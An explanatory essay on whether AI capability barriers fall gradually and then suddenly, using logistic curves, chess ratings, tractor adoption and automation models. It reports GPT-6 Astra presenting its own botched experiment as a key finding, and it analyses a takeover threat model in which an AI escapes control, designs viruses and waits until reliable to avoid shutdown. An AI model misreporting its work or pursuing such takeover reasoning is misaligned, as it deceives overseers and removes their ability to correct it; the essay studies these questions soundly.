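# Whether barriers to AI capability fall gradually and then suddenly

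## What it means for barriers to fall gradually and then suddenly

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use "gradually and then suddenly" to describe one possible course of its progress, in which AI systems overcome their limitations one at a time for years, and then the remaining limitations disappear, or stop mattering, within a short period. The phrase comes from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), in which Bill asks Mike Campbell how he went bankrupt. "Two ways," Mike answers. "Gradually and then suddenly." *New release*, Ciocia's essay for the publisher Wordsworth Editions, classes the line as a wisecrack, but it also describes bankruptcy quite well. A man's debts can mount for years with no visible consequence until the day he cannot pay, and the bill that ruins him may be no larger than the first one he ignored. Or his creditors can panic together and all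 call in their loans in the same week. Bankruptcy is sudden in both cases, but for different reasons, and the phrase is ambiguous in the same way when people apply it to AI.

*Gradually, then Suddenly*, a July 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, applies the phrase to AI. Its author, Ethan Mollick, is an entrepreneurship professor who writes about using AI. He argued that people ignore a new technology for a long time because it is worse than the old alternative, then switch when a small improvement makes it better. He advised readers to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI could almost do, and to try them again on each new model. His own entry was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could do at the time. The disagreement is over how the tasks on such a list become possible.

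### Barriers in late 2026

A barrier here is something AI cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably enough, that keeps it from reaching a stated goal. The definition includes a goal because the same weakness can block one use of AI and be harmless in another.

One example is the goal of doing an office job without supervision. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models regular work from their employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They graded the results by the standard they apply to staff. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading points on average. That still falls short, because a human would have to find and fix the other 35%. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text to work with that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then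 presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six models, including two newer ones from the same companies, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

A second barrier keeps AI from running a business. For One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also from November 2026, Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a company that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the service's first issues. Mollick thought the plan was as good as one from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before any real launch, so his judgment that AI probably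 cannot yet run a business consistently by itself is an informed guess. He had firmer evidence about the model's taste. When he asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course, it first produced a website he found accurate but joyless, then a children's game with bells to ring. It fixed each problem within minutes of his pointing it out, but noticed none of them itself.

Some barriers are single unsolved problems. AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and several other famous conjectures in 2026, but P versus NP remains open. This is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. According to the Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thinks, for the first time, that a solution may be near.

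A barrier falls when AI can do a task well enough for the goal. One fell while Hong and colleagues were building their test. They dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

### Two claims, and the steady alternative

"Gradually and then suddenly" can mean two things. *Clustered fall* is the claim that several barriers fall in much less time than the earlier ones took. *Sudden effect* is the claim that AI's usefulness or impact jumps even though the barriers fell at an even pace. The alternative to both is *steady progress*, in which barriers keep falling at about the same rate and AI becomes a little more useful each time one falls.

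An example shows how they differ. Suppose a small firm wants an AI to prepare its annual accounts without an accountant, and five barriers stand in the way. The table gives two imaginary histories, counted in months from when the first barrier falls.

| Barrier | Falls in month (even history) | Falls in month (clustered history) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scanned receipts | 0 | 0 |
| Putting each payment in the right category | 12 | 22 |
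| Matching the books to the bank statement | 24 | 44 |
| Noticing a missing document and asking for it | 36 | 46 |
| Catching its own mistakes | 48 | 48 |

Suppose also that any one of these weaknesses forces the accountant to redo everything. Then in both histories the AI is worth almost nothing in month 47, and in month 48 it replaces the accountant. The owner of the firm, who sees only the accountant's bills, could not tell which history happened.

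In the even history, someone counting barriers could predict the date of the sudden effect. By month 40, four barriers have fallen, twelve months apart, and simple extrapolation correctly puts the last in month 48. In the clustered history, only two barriers have fallen by month 40, 22 months apart. The same extrapolation puts the other three in months 44, 66 and 88, so the forecast for the finished system is more than three years too late.

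If each fallen barrier instead saves the accountant a fifth of the hours, and the dates stay the same, the history with evenly spaced dates shows steady progress with no jump. The dates are enough to show whether the barriers fell in a cluster, but a claim that the effect was sudden also needs an account of how usefulness depends on the barriers. People who argue from one to the other often leave that account out.

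### The S-shaped curve

The table cheats in giving each barrier a date. Real models go from failing at a task nearly always, to succeeding sometimes, to succeeding nearly always, and researchers commonly describe that passage with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

*Success* is the fraction of attempts that are correct, between 0 and 1. *Ability* is a number for the model and *difficulty* a number for the task, both on the same scale so that one can be subtracted from the other. The slope, *a*, sets how quickly success rises as ability passes difficulty. The exponential function, *exp*, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. When ability equals difficulty, the power is zero, exp(0) is 1, and success is one half. Success is close to 0 when ability is far below difficulty, because the exponential is very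 large, and approaches 1 when ability is far above difficulty, because the exponential shrinks toward zero.

Ability in this formula means *underlying ability*, a single number inferred from many tests that is supposed to explain how well a model does on each of them. A *threshold* is the level of underlying ability around which models go from rarely succeeding at a task to usually succeeding.

A steeper slope makes the threshold sharper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, or standard tests, with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ability of 150, it should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Rearranging the formula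 shows that the points of ability needed to climb from 20% to 80% equal 2 ln(4), or about 2.77, divided by the slope. This is roughly 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

Suppose ability rises by ten points a year. Over the first three years, as ability rises from 100 to 130, the expected ARC-AGI score would stay below 4%. Over the next two years, the score would rise to 72%. Anyone watching only the score would see a long stall and then a breakthrough, even though ability had risen at the same rate throughout.

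Results on the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, resemble the foot of this curve. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. If one logistic curve described all the projects, a second gain in ability of the same size would raise the score to about 59%, adding 43 percentage points where the first gain added about 14. This calculation is not a forecast, because the projects differ widely in difficulty and nobody knows that the next gain will match the last.

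A fast rise in performance does not by itself show whether ability rose suddenly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. This could have happened because ability improved in a burst, or because it improved steadily through a range where small gains raise the win rate sharply.

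Several barriers can also fall close together while progress stays steady. If ability rises ten points a year, models reach even odds of success on tasks of difficulty 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 at a rate of one task a year. If the difficulties are instead 100, 118, 137, 138 and 140, models reach even odds on the last three within four months of each other. The disagreement over whether barriers fall in clusters is therefore partly about how the difficulties of the remaining tasks are spaced, which is hard to know before a model succeeds at any of them.

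Doing a task "reliably enough" can require much more ability than a 50% success rate does. To succeed 99 times in 100, a model needs about 4.6/a points of ability beyond the task's difficulty, where a is the slope. That is 22 points for a slope like ARC-AGI's and 57 for one like WeirdML's.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index infers ability

Nobody can observe underlying ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates it by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI likens the result to chess Elo ratings, since each model gets one number for its ability and each benchmark gets a corresponding number for its difficulty.

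Researchers need a common scale because a test no longer separates good models once they all score near 100%. Researchers then move to a harder test, which older models may never have taken. Models that took both tests link the two. Say that model P scores 20% on an old test and model Q scores 80%, while on a new test Q scores 20% and model R scores 80%. P and R have no test in common, but if both tests have a slope of 0.2, the formula puts Q about 14 points above P and R about 14 above Q, so R is about 28 points above P.

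In practice the slopes are also unknown, so Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It publishes a range of plausible values around each model's figure. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end reveals little about where on the curve the model stands. The calculation uses no release dates or information about computing power, so it does not assume that the index rises steadily or speeds up over the years.

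The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October 2026, just behind the leaders.

The estimates are weakest for the hardest tests, which are the most relevant to the barriers that remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly all the models that have taken them are on the flat lower end of the curve, where a test slightly out of reach and one far out of reach produce almost the same scores. A high index also doesn't guarantee that a model will clear a given barrier. The two models at the top of the index in November 2026 were among the six that failed Hong's test of office work.

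### Time horizons

A second measure, the *time horizon*, uses task length instead of an abstract scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it is more reliable on easier tasks. The best-known series of time horizons comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this series alongside the index, after taking the logarithm of each horizon. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from one hour to two counts the same as an increase from twenty to forty, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a graph. There is dispute over whether a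 straight line in either measure amounts to steady progress.

### Five views

Mollick's 2024 essay argues that steady progress crosses thresholds, so AI becomes useful for one task after another with little warning. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Mollick adds that one missing part can hold back a whole system, which then improves suddenly when someone supplies that part. Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of MIT hold that ability rises broadly and evenly across thousands of work tasks. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) contrasts this smooth rise with sudden surges. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, argues that each solved problem uncovers more of a larger one, so the barriers that fall slowly continue to limit the speed of progress. The remaining view is that AI will speed up AI research and so bring down the other barriers together.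 This view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of machines that design better machines, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* treats it as an open possibility after the Riemann proof.

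## The view that steady progress crosses thresholds

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, set out this view in a short essay in December 2025, arguing that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. In a passage that Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reprints, he wrote that steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. By his account, the first 120 years of improvement had no effect on horses, but between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

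Jones gave two more examples. Chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them.) By Jones's account, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of his games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. The other example came from Jones's own job, part of which was answering technical questions from new staff. In December 2024, Anthropic's AI, Claude, began to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions he used to get had disappeared.

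In 2026 a post on the discussion forum LessWrong applied the same argument to dangerous AI. It defended a story from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which an AI called Sable learns to escape its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, and then takes over the world. Critics, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, had objected that AI improves too gradually for this to happen with so little warning. The post argued that they were confusing how quickly an AI's intelligence rises with how quickly it becomes able to outwit people. Even an AI that gained one IQ point a day, according to the post, would go fairly suddenly from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them.

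Jones claims only that the effect is sudden. The LessWrong author also expects several dangerous abilities to arrive close together. That would mean barriers fall in a cluster, which needs a separate argument.

### How long a crossing takes

The logistic curve makes it possible to say how sudden a crossing should be. Rearranged, it reads

a × (ability − difficulty) = ln(success / (1 − success))

At 90% success the right-hand side is ln(9), and at 10% it is −ln(9). The two are 2 ln(9) apart, which equals ln(81), or about 4.4. A model therefore needs 4.4/a more points of ability to go from 10% to 90%, and if ability rises by g points a year,

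crossing time in years = 4.4 / (a × g)

At ten points a year, the crossing takes 5.5 years on a test with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 2.1 years on one with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21.

The formula does not include the task's difficulty, so if the slope and the rate of progress are the same, AI crosses the threshold as quickly on a task it has approached for fifty years as on one it has approached for five. The longer the approach, the more sudden the crossing looks by comparison. jzhao's *step changes from steady progress* describes how this misleads people, who get used to the flat part of the curve, mistake the slow approach for a wide margin, and assume they have about as long left as it took to get there.

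The formula also assumes that the competitor AI is overtaking does not improve. If the competitor improves by h points a year, the crossing time becomes 4.4 / (a × (g − h)). The crossing time doubles if the competitor improves half as fast as the AI.

### The grandmaster's ten years

Elo ratings come with their own logistic curve, so anyone can check Jones's chess example. A player's expected score is

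1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A player who scores 90% is rated 382 points above the opponent, and one who scores 10% is rated 382 points below. To bring the grandmaster's score down from 90% to 10%, the computer therefore has to gain about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years it gains 500 points, which brings the grandmaster down to about 34%. Reaching 10% in ten years would require a gain of 76 points a year.

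Draws make the gap larger. Jones wrote of winning and losing, but Elo's formula predicts a score in which a draw counts as half a win. If the grandmaster drew the other 10% of his games both times, his score would fall from 95% to 5%, which takes 1,023 points, or about 20 years. These figures hold only within Elo's formula, because according to *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025), the same score can reflect different gaps in strength depending on how many games were draws.

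Draws also make the crossing more gradual. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) models draws on the reasoning that players of similar strength should draw more often than mismatched ones. A human champion therefore stops winning before he starts losing regularly. When the world champion Vladimir Kramnik tied an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, he won two games, lost two and drew four.

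Jones's figure of ten years could still be right if progress was uneven. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a rating list since 1984, when the top program was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes two later ratings from the same list, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020. The average gain over the whole period was about 54 points a year, close to Jones's annual figure. But the top rating on the list was 3238 in September 2008, so the gain was about 58 points a year up to 2006, nearly 150 a year for the next two years, and 27 a year after that. Some of the jump may come from hardware, because the association tests programs on the computers of the day.

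Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human in 2006, was rated 2851. A player of that strength would score 90% against a program rated 2469. A straight line between the 1984 and 2006 program ratings reaches that level in about 1998. The same player would score 10% against a program rated 3233, a rating the best program had reached by September 2008. On these rough figures, the crossing did take about ten years, though it came two years earlier than Jones put it. It was that short because progress was unsteady. The dates are approximate, since three matches between top players and programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003, a couple of years before the ratings would predict equality.

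Whether chess progress was steady depends on the scale. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten described an equivalent system, ExpElo, which predicts the same results from the ratio between ratings. A straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in ExpElo. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation uses equal steps of 200 Elo points to sort human players into classes. That is a reasonable argument for chess, but most tasks have no such tradition. The choice of scale doesn't affect how long a crossing takes, since the grandmaster's score passes 90% and 10% on the same dates in either system.

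It matters more which human the programs are compared with. In 1957 a chess program played at about beginner level, roughly 800 Elo, and AI Impacts found that programs took about 49 years from then to pass the best human rating. Players of different strengths could each have described the sudden change that Jones does, but in different decades. Programs overtook human players as a group slowly, and the change looks sudden only from a single player's position.

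### What replaced the horse

Horses are the weaker of Jones's historical examples, although his figure for engines holds up. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 steam engine turned 0.5% of its fuel's energy into work, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. Steam engines reached 20% by 1900, according to the economist Brad DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. That is an average improvement of about 22% a decade.

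But the horse was replaced by tractors, cars and lorries that ran on internal combustion, not steam. Karl Benz's petrol engine of 1886 was less than 5% efficient, while steam engines had passed 10% decades earlier. If efficiency were what mattered, steam should have displaced the farm horse first. Farmers needed a machine small enough to steer between rows of growing crops, and early steam ploughs and petrol tractors were enormous. A smooth trend in engine efficiency combines several technologies and leaves out the qualities that determined which of them replaced the horse.

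Steam also affected the demand for horses well before 1920. *learning more from horse employment history* describes how railway competition cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Steam had crossed a threshold in travel between cities, but the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains created a lot of local work carrying goods and people to and from stations.

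The dates of the American collapse are wrong too. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), an economic history of the tractor, shows that the number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, so the 90% fall took about four decades. The table gives its estimates of pulling power on American farms.

| Year | Power from animals (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of all pulling power |
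|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 97% |

Animal power fell by about half between 1930 and 1950. The tractors' share followed an S-shaped curve. A logistic curve drawn through the 1920 and 1960 figures gives 32% for 1930, 65% for 1940 and 88% for 1950, close to the actual shares. On that curve, the share takes 32 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

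The crossing was slow partly because a farm horse did many jobs, and tractors became able to do them one at a time. Early tractors could plough and harrow. In 1924 the McCormick-Deering Farmall became the first that could also cultivate between growing rows, and rubber tyres, new in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. The crossing was also slow because horses and their feed became cheaper as tractors spread, which kept horses competitive for longer, like the improving competitor in the formula. By 1925 a mature horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation.

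Counting animals also hides how early farmers came to prefer tractors. Their purchases shifted much faster than the horse population did, because a horse bought in 1920 might work for another decade or more. In most years after the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power, although they still supplied 60% of the existing pulling power in 1930.

The number of horses off farms did fall suddenly. One estimate that Olmstead and Rhode cite puts it at 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 82%. Jones could have used this decline to make his point.

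### New staff and coding agents

Jones's essay does not measure AI ability over time, as it does engine efficiency and Elo. In *Horses*, a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter pointed out that the corresponding series for AI is capital spending. Spending is an input to AI, so its growth doesn't show that ability rose steadily.

Jones's evidence about the crossing is better. In the chart that Conffab describes, Claude's monthly answers to technical questions at Anthropic rise sharply from October 2024 and pass the human answers by early 2025, while the human answers decline more gradually. Part of the rise could be new demand, since people may ask a machine things they would not have bothered a colleague with. New demand is a less likely explanation for the 80% drop in questions reaching Jones, though some of that drop may reflect staff learning to ask Claude first.

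The LessWrong author's main AI example is coding. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7, coding agents were somewhat useful, but their errors led to further errors and they did not speed up experienced developers. By November, with Claude Opus 4.5, they were changing how programmers worked. The author saw a series of improved versions in between, with no sign of a new kind of system. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported around then that it had written all the code he contributed in thirty days, about 40,000 new lines. He recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write simple commands and worked for only seconds or minutes at a time.

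Nine months is a very short time to cross a threshold. If success on some typical job went from 10% to 90% in that time while ability rose ten points a year, the slope would have to be about 0.59, nearly three times as steep as ARC-AGI's. If success rose only from 30% to 80%, a slope of 0.3 would be enough. Nobody measured a fixed set of jobs across those months in a way that would settle which happened, and ability may have risen faster than ten points a year. The tools were also changing. Cherny's long runs relied on a Claude Code feature that can send the agent back to work when it tries to stop. The coding case shows that usefulness can change a great deal in under a year, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying ability was rising steadily.

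### When several thresholds come together

Steep curves make each barrier fall quickly, but they do not make different barriers fall closer together in time. If two tasks have difficulties d₁ and d₂, and AI ability grows by g per year, AI reaches even odds of success on them (d₂ − d₁)/g years apart, whatever the slope.

For a group of tasks with the same slope, spread over D points of difficulty, the time from 10% success on the easiest to 90% on the hardest is

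(D + 4.4/a) / g

With ARC-AGI's slope and ten points of progress a year, that is 2.6 years if the tasks lie within five points of each other and 7.1 years if they are spread over fifty points.

Barriers that look clustered when AI first succeeds half the time may fall years apart when people need high reliability, even if the tasks are equally difficult. If AI improved by ten points a year, it would reach 50% on WeirdML and ARC-AGI at the same time, but 99% on ARC-AGI about three and a half years sooner than on WeirdML.

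The LessWrong author gives two reasons to expect dangerous abilities to cluster. All of them depend strongly on general intelligence, and none requires performance far beyond the best humans. The first reason puts the abilities on a common scale but does not show how far apart they are. The second would place them close together if the best human performance in every field were at about the same point on that scale, but it does not seem to be. AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that six leading models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work.

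The author concedes that the abilities might not emerge at the same time or in the same model, which would give people time to study each one before the combination became dangerous, but argues that this may not help much. Researchers may not be tracking every dangerous ability, and models have already become decent at breaking other models' safeguards without being trained for it. AI that is good at AI research could quickly develop whichever abilities were still missing. The other abilities would also keep improving while one lagged, so if automated AI research took longer than expected, AI would be even more persuasive by the time it arrived.

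That last point is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on clustering. Suppose a takeover requires four abilities and three of them come years early. The danger still arrives with the fourth, and by then the first three are well past their thresholds. For the same reason, steady progress on each ability can give very little warning of the combined danger. But the delay also gives people time to see persuasive or virus-designing AI at work and restrict it. The author doubts that anyone would know what to do with such knowledge, but that doubt is about institutions and would apply just as much if the abilities improved slowly.

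AI may also become dangerous at a lower success rate than it needs to be useful for work. An employer wants an agent that nearly always succeeds, but an attacker who can retry with little effort and without being noticed needs only one success. With a 5% chance per attempt, 14 independent attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one. For that kind of harm, the threshold is near the bottom of the curve, before the steep part that makes AI useful. A takeover attempt is different if the first failure would expose the AI and lead people to shut it down, because the AI then has reason to wait until it is reliable.

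The LessWrong author suggests watching for a substantial AI research paper written by AI as an early warning, and thinks AI could be doing most AI research 9 to 12 months after that. The author gives coding agents about the same time to go from somewhat useful to transformative. Research would follow the same timetable only if its curve is as steep as coding's and ability keeps rising as fast.

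## The view that one missing part holds back the whole

Thresholds apply to single tasks, but much useful work is a bundle of tasks. AI could not take over the small firm's accounts, for example, until it had mastered the last part. Mollick argued in December 2025 that a system works only as well as its worst components, so until a lab fixes it, a single weakness can persuade people that AI will never do something it can already mostly do.

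Mollick's main example is the slide deck. By his account, AI models had for over a year been able to condense a book into the content of a presentation, but their slides were a little dull because AI companies had them write code that assembled a PowerPoint file. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text, and Google's NotebookLM used it to draw each slide as a single picture. Mollick got decks in whatever style he asked for, including 1980s punk.

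These are one user's impressions of a few decks. Mollick thought the old method of building slides with code was useful and had improved a lot, while the new method produced pictures that users could not edit. The example also does not show that image quality jumped, because it could have improved gradually over the four years since Mollick tried a similar prompt in 2021, until slides became readable. In that case, the missing part crossed a threshold, and the effect was large because documents and other visual work also depended on better images.

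Mollick's other example comes from medicine. A Cochrane review combines the findings of studies on a medical question, and systematic reviews of this kind often take over a year. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the otto-SR paper, reports that an AI system reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which its developers equated to about 12 work-years. But the system could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Mollick wrote that these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but that they meant an expert still had to handle the unusual cases.

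*AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report in which Justin Clark of Bond University objects that the system did only two of a review's big tasks. It did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. A revised abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, adds bias assessment as a third task and no longer mentions two days. The system beat human reviewers on two of the three tasks, catching 96.7% of the relevant articles compared with their 81.7%, and extracting 93.1% of the data correctly compared with their 79.7%. The reviews are better evidence that AI can be excellent at some parts of a job while several others are missing than that one small part was holding everything back.

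### Parts that multiply

Suppose a process has ten parts, all of which must work, and that they fail independently of each other. The chance that the whole process works is then the product of the chances for the parts:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

If nine parts of a process work 99% of the time and the tenth works 10% of the time, the whole process works 9% of the time. Raising the tenth part to 95% raises the whole to 87%. If all ten parts instead start at 80% and rise together to 95%, the whole rises from 11% to 60%. In both cases the process goes from nearly useless to fairly good, so someone who watched only the output would have to test the parts separately to find out whether one had held it back. The second case also starts out worse than Mollick's rule about the worst component suggests, because the process fails 89% of the time when no part fails more than 20% of the time.

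Mollick calls the lagging part a *reverse salient*, a term he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Hughes studied how electrical systems developed and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. A salient is a stretch of a military front line that bulges forward, so a reverse salient is a stretch that has fallen behind.

The multiplication explains why AI labs would aim at reverse salients. Perfecting a part that works 99% of the time raises the output by 1%, while perfecting one that works 10% of the time raises it tenfold. The gain also depends on the other parts. Raising one part from 0.1 to 0.95 adds 0.78 to the output if the other nine are at 0.99, but less than 0.002 if they are at 0.5. A lab therefore has little reason to fix a weakness until the other parts work well. Mollick's example is mathematics, which improved rapidly after it became an obvious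 obstacle. He named memory, real-time learning and physical action as possible next targets.

However, multiplying the success rates of each part doesn't suit all work. The test of data extraction covered about nine data points per study. If errors were independent, human reviewers would get all nine right in only 13% of studies, and the AI in 53%. Human reviews are still useful because a few wrong numbers often don't change the conclusion. When the AI system redid the 12 Cochrane reviews, it changed the statistical significance of the results in three. Multiplication suits work that one mistake can ruin, such as a program that must run. Economists apply a milder version of this model to whole economies, where weak links limit growth, as Autor summarises in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

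### Long chains of steps

A long task multiplies in the same way if each step depends on the one before. With a chance *e* of error at each step, an AI completes a chain of L steps with probability (1 − e)^L. That probability is one half when

L = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)

or roughly 0.69/e for small errors. At an error rate of 1% per step, the AI completes half of all chains that are 69 steps long. At 0.1% it completes half of those that are 693 steps long. For a job of exactly 200 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 13% to 82%, although a test of single steps would show only a rise from 99% to 99.9%.

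This can happen without any acceleration in ability. Near the top of the logistic curve, each point of ability gained cuts the error rate by a constant factor. With a slope like ARC-AGI's and ten points of progress a year, the error rate would fall about eightfold a year, and the length of chain that the AI completes half the time would grow by about the same factor. An employer with one 200-step job would see sudden progress even though time horizons were growing at a regular rate.

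The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the AI notices and corrects nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and the AI can complete a chain of steps ten times as long without getting better at the individual steps. Checking its own work could be the missing part in many long tasks, as it was when Claude Fable 5.2 rebuilt the literature course for Mollick.

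### Why firms adopt AI in bundles

Often a person does the parts that AI cannot, which changes how much those parts hold back the whole. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities are multiplied together. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 as an image for production in which every step has to go well. In Imas's explanation of the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. For a fixed rent, the firm can have a machine do a task at quality θ. The worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

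In a job with three tasks, a worker who divides the day equally does each task at quality 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality θ, the worker has 50% more time for each of the other two and does them at quality 1.5. Output becomes θ × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25θ, which is higher than before if θ is above 0.44, so a machine less than half as good as the worker can help. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If machines take over two tasks, the worker spends the whole day on the third and does it at quality 3, so output is 3θ².

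If each machine's rent equals three units of output, one machine pays for itself once 2.25θ − 3 exceeds 1, which requires a quality of 1.78. Two machines pay for themselves once 3θ² − 6 exceeds 1, which requires a quality of only 1.53, because each machine makes the other more valuable. As machines improve smoothly, the firm therefore rents none until quality reaches 1.53, then rents two at once, and output jumps from 1 to 7. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this kind of adoption "lumpy" and expects firms to buy packages of tools.

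The firm's profit doesn't jump when its output does. At the switching point, the two machines cost exactly as much as they add in revenue, and profit rises smoothly from there. A sudden effect can therefore be large for customers or workers but barely show in the firm's accounts.

Workers may get little warning before they lose their jobs. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise wages, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. But Imas points out that a firm gains most from automating a job's last remaining task, because it then saves the whole wage. A commenter on Imas's article concluded that firms would wait until others had automated 19 of a job's 20 tasks, then invest in automating the twentieth and displace the workers overnight. Imas expects jobs with few tasks to be at particular risk, such as long-haul trucking, which is mostly driving.

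The focus mechanism also makes that sudden ending less likely. In the three-task example, the worker does the last task at quality 3, so a machine must reach 3 to take over without reducing output. That is almost twice the quality at which the first two machines became worthwhile. A job could therefore keep one human task for much longer than its earlier automation would suggest.

### When neighbouring steps move together

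Firms have another reason to automate steps in groups, which is that checking AI's work takes human time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study production as a sequence of steps in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A firm can have AI do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the result of the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats all of those steps. The expected human time is the time it takes to check the last step once, divided by the chance that the AI gets every step right.

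Suppose a firm has an easy step that takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. Using AI would take an average of 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes, so the firm keeps the step manual. Two such steps in a row take 16 minutes by hand but an average of only 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, if AI does both and the firm checks once at the end, so the firm hands both to AI. Now suppose a hard step comes between them. It takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds at it 30% of the time. The firm then does all three steps by hand, including the two easy ones it would otherwise have given to AI. If AI's success rate on the hard step rises from 30% to 36%, handing AI both that step and the easy one before it becomes faster than doing them by hand, so a small improvement at one step leads the firm to automate two.

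A chain can also save time when it includes a step that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that considered three steps separately would assign two of them to a person because using AI would take longer, and the total would be 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three in a chain cuts the total to 15.6. AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time, but each failed attempt wastes only one short check.

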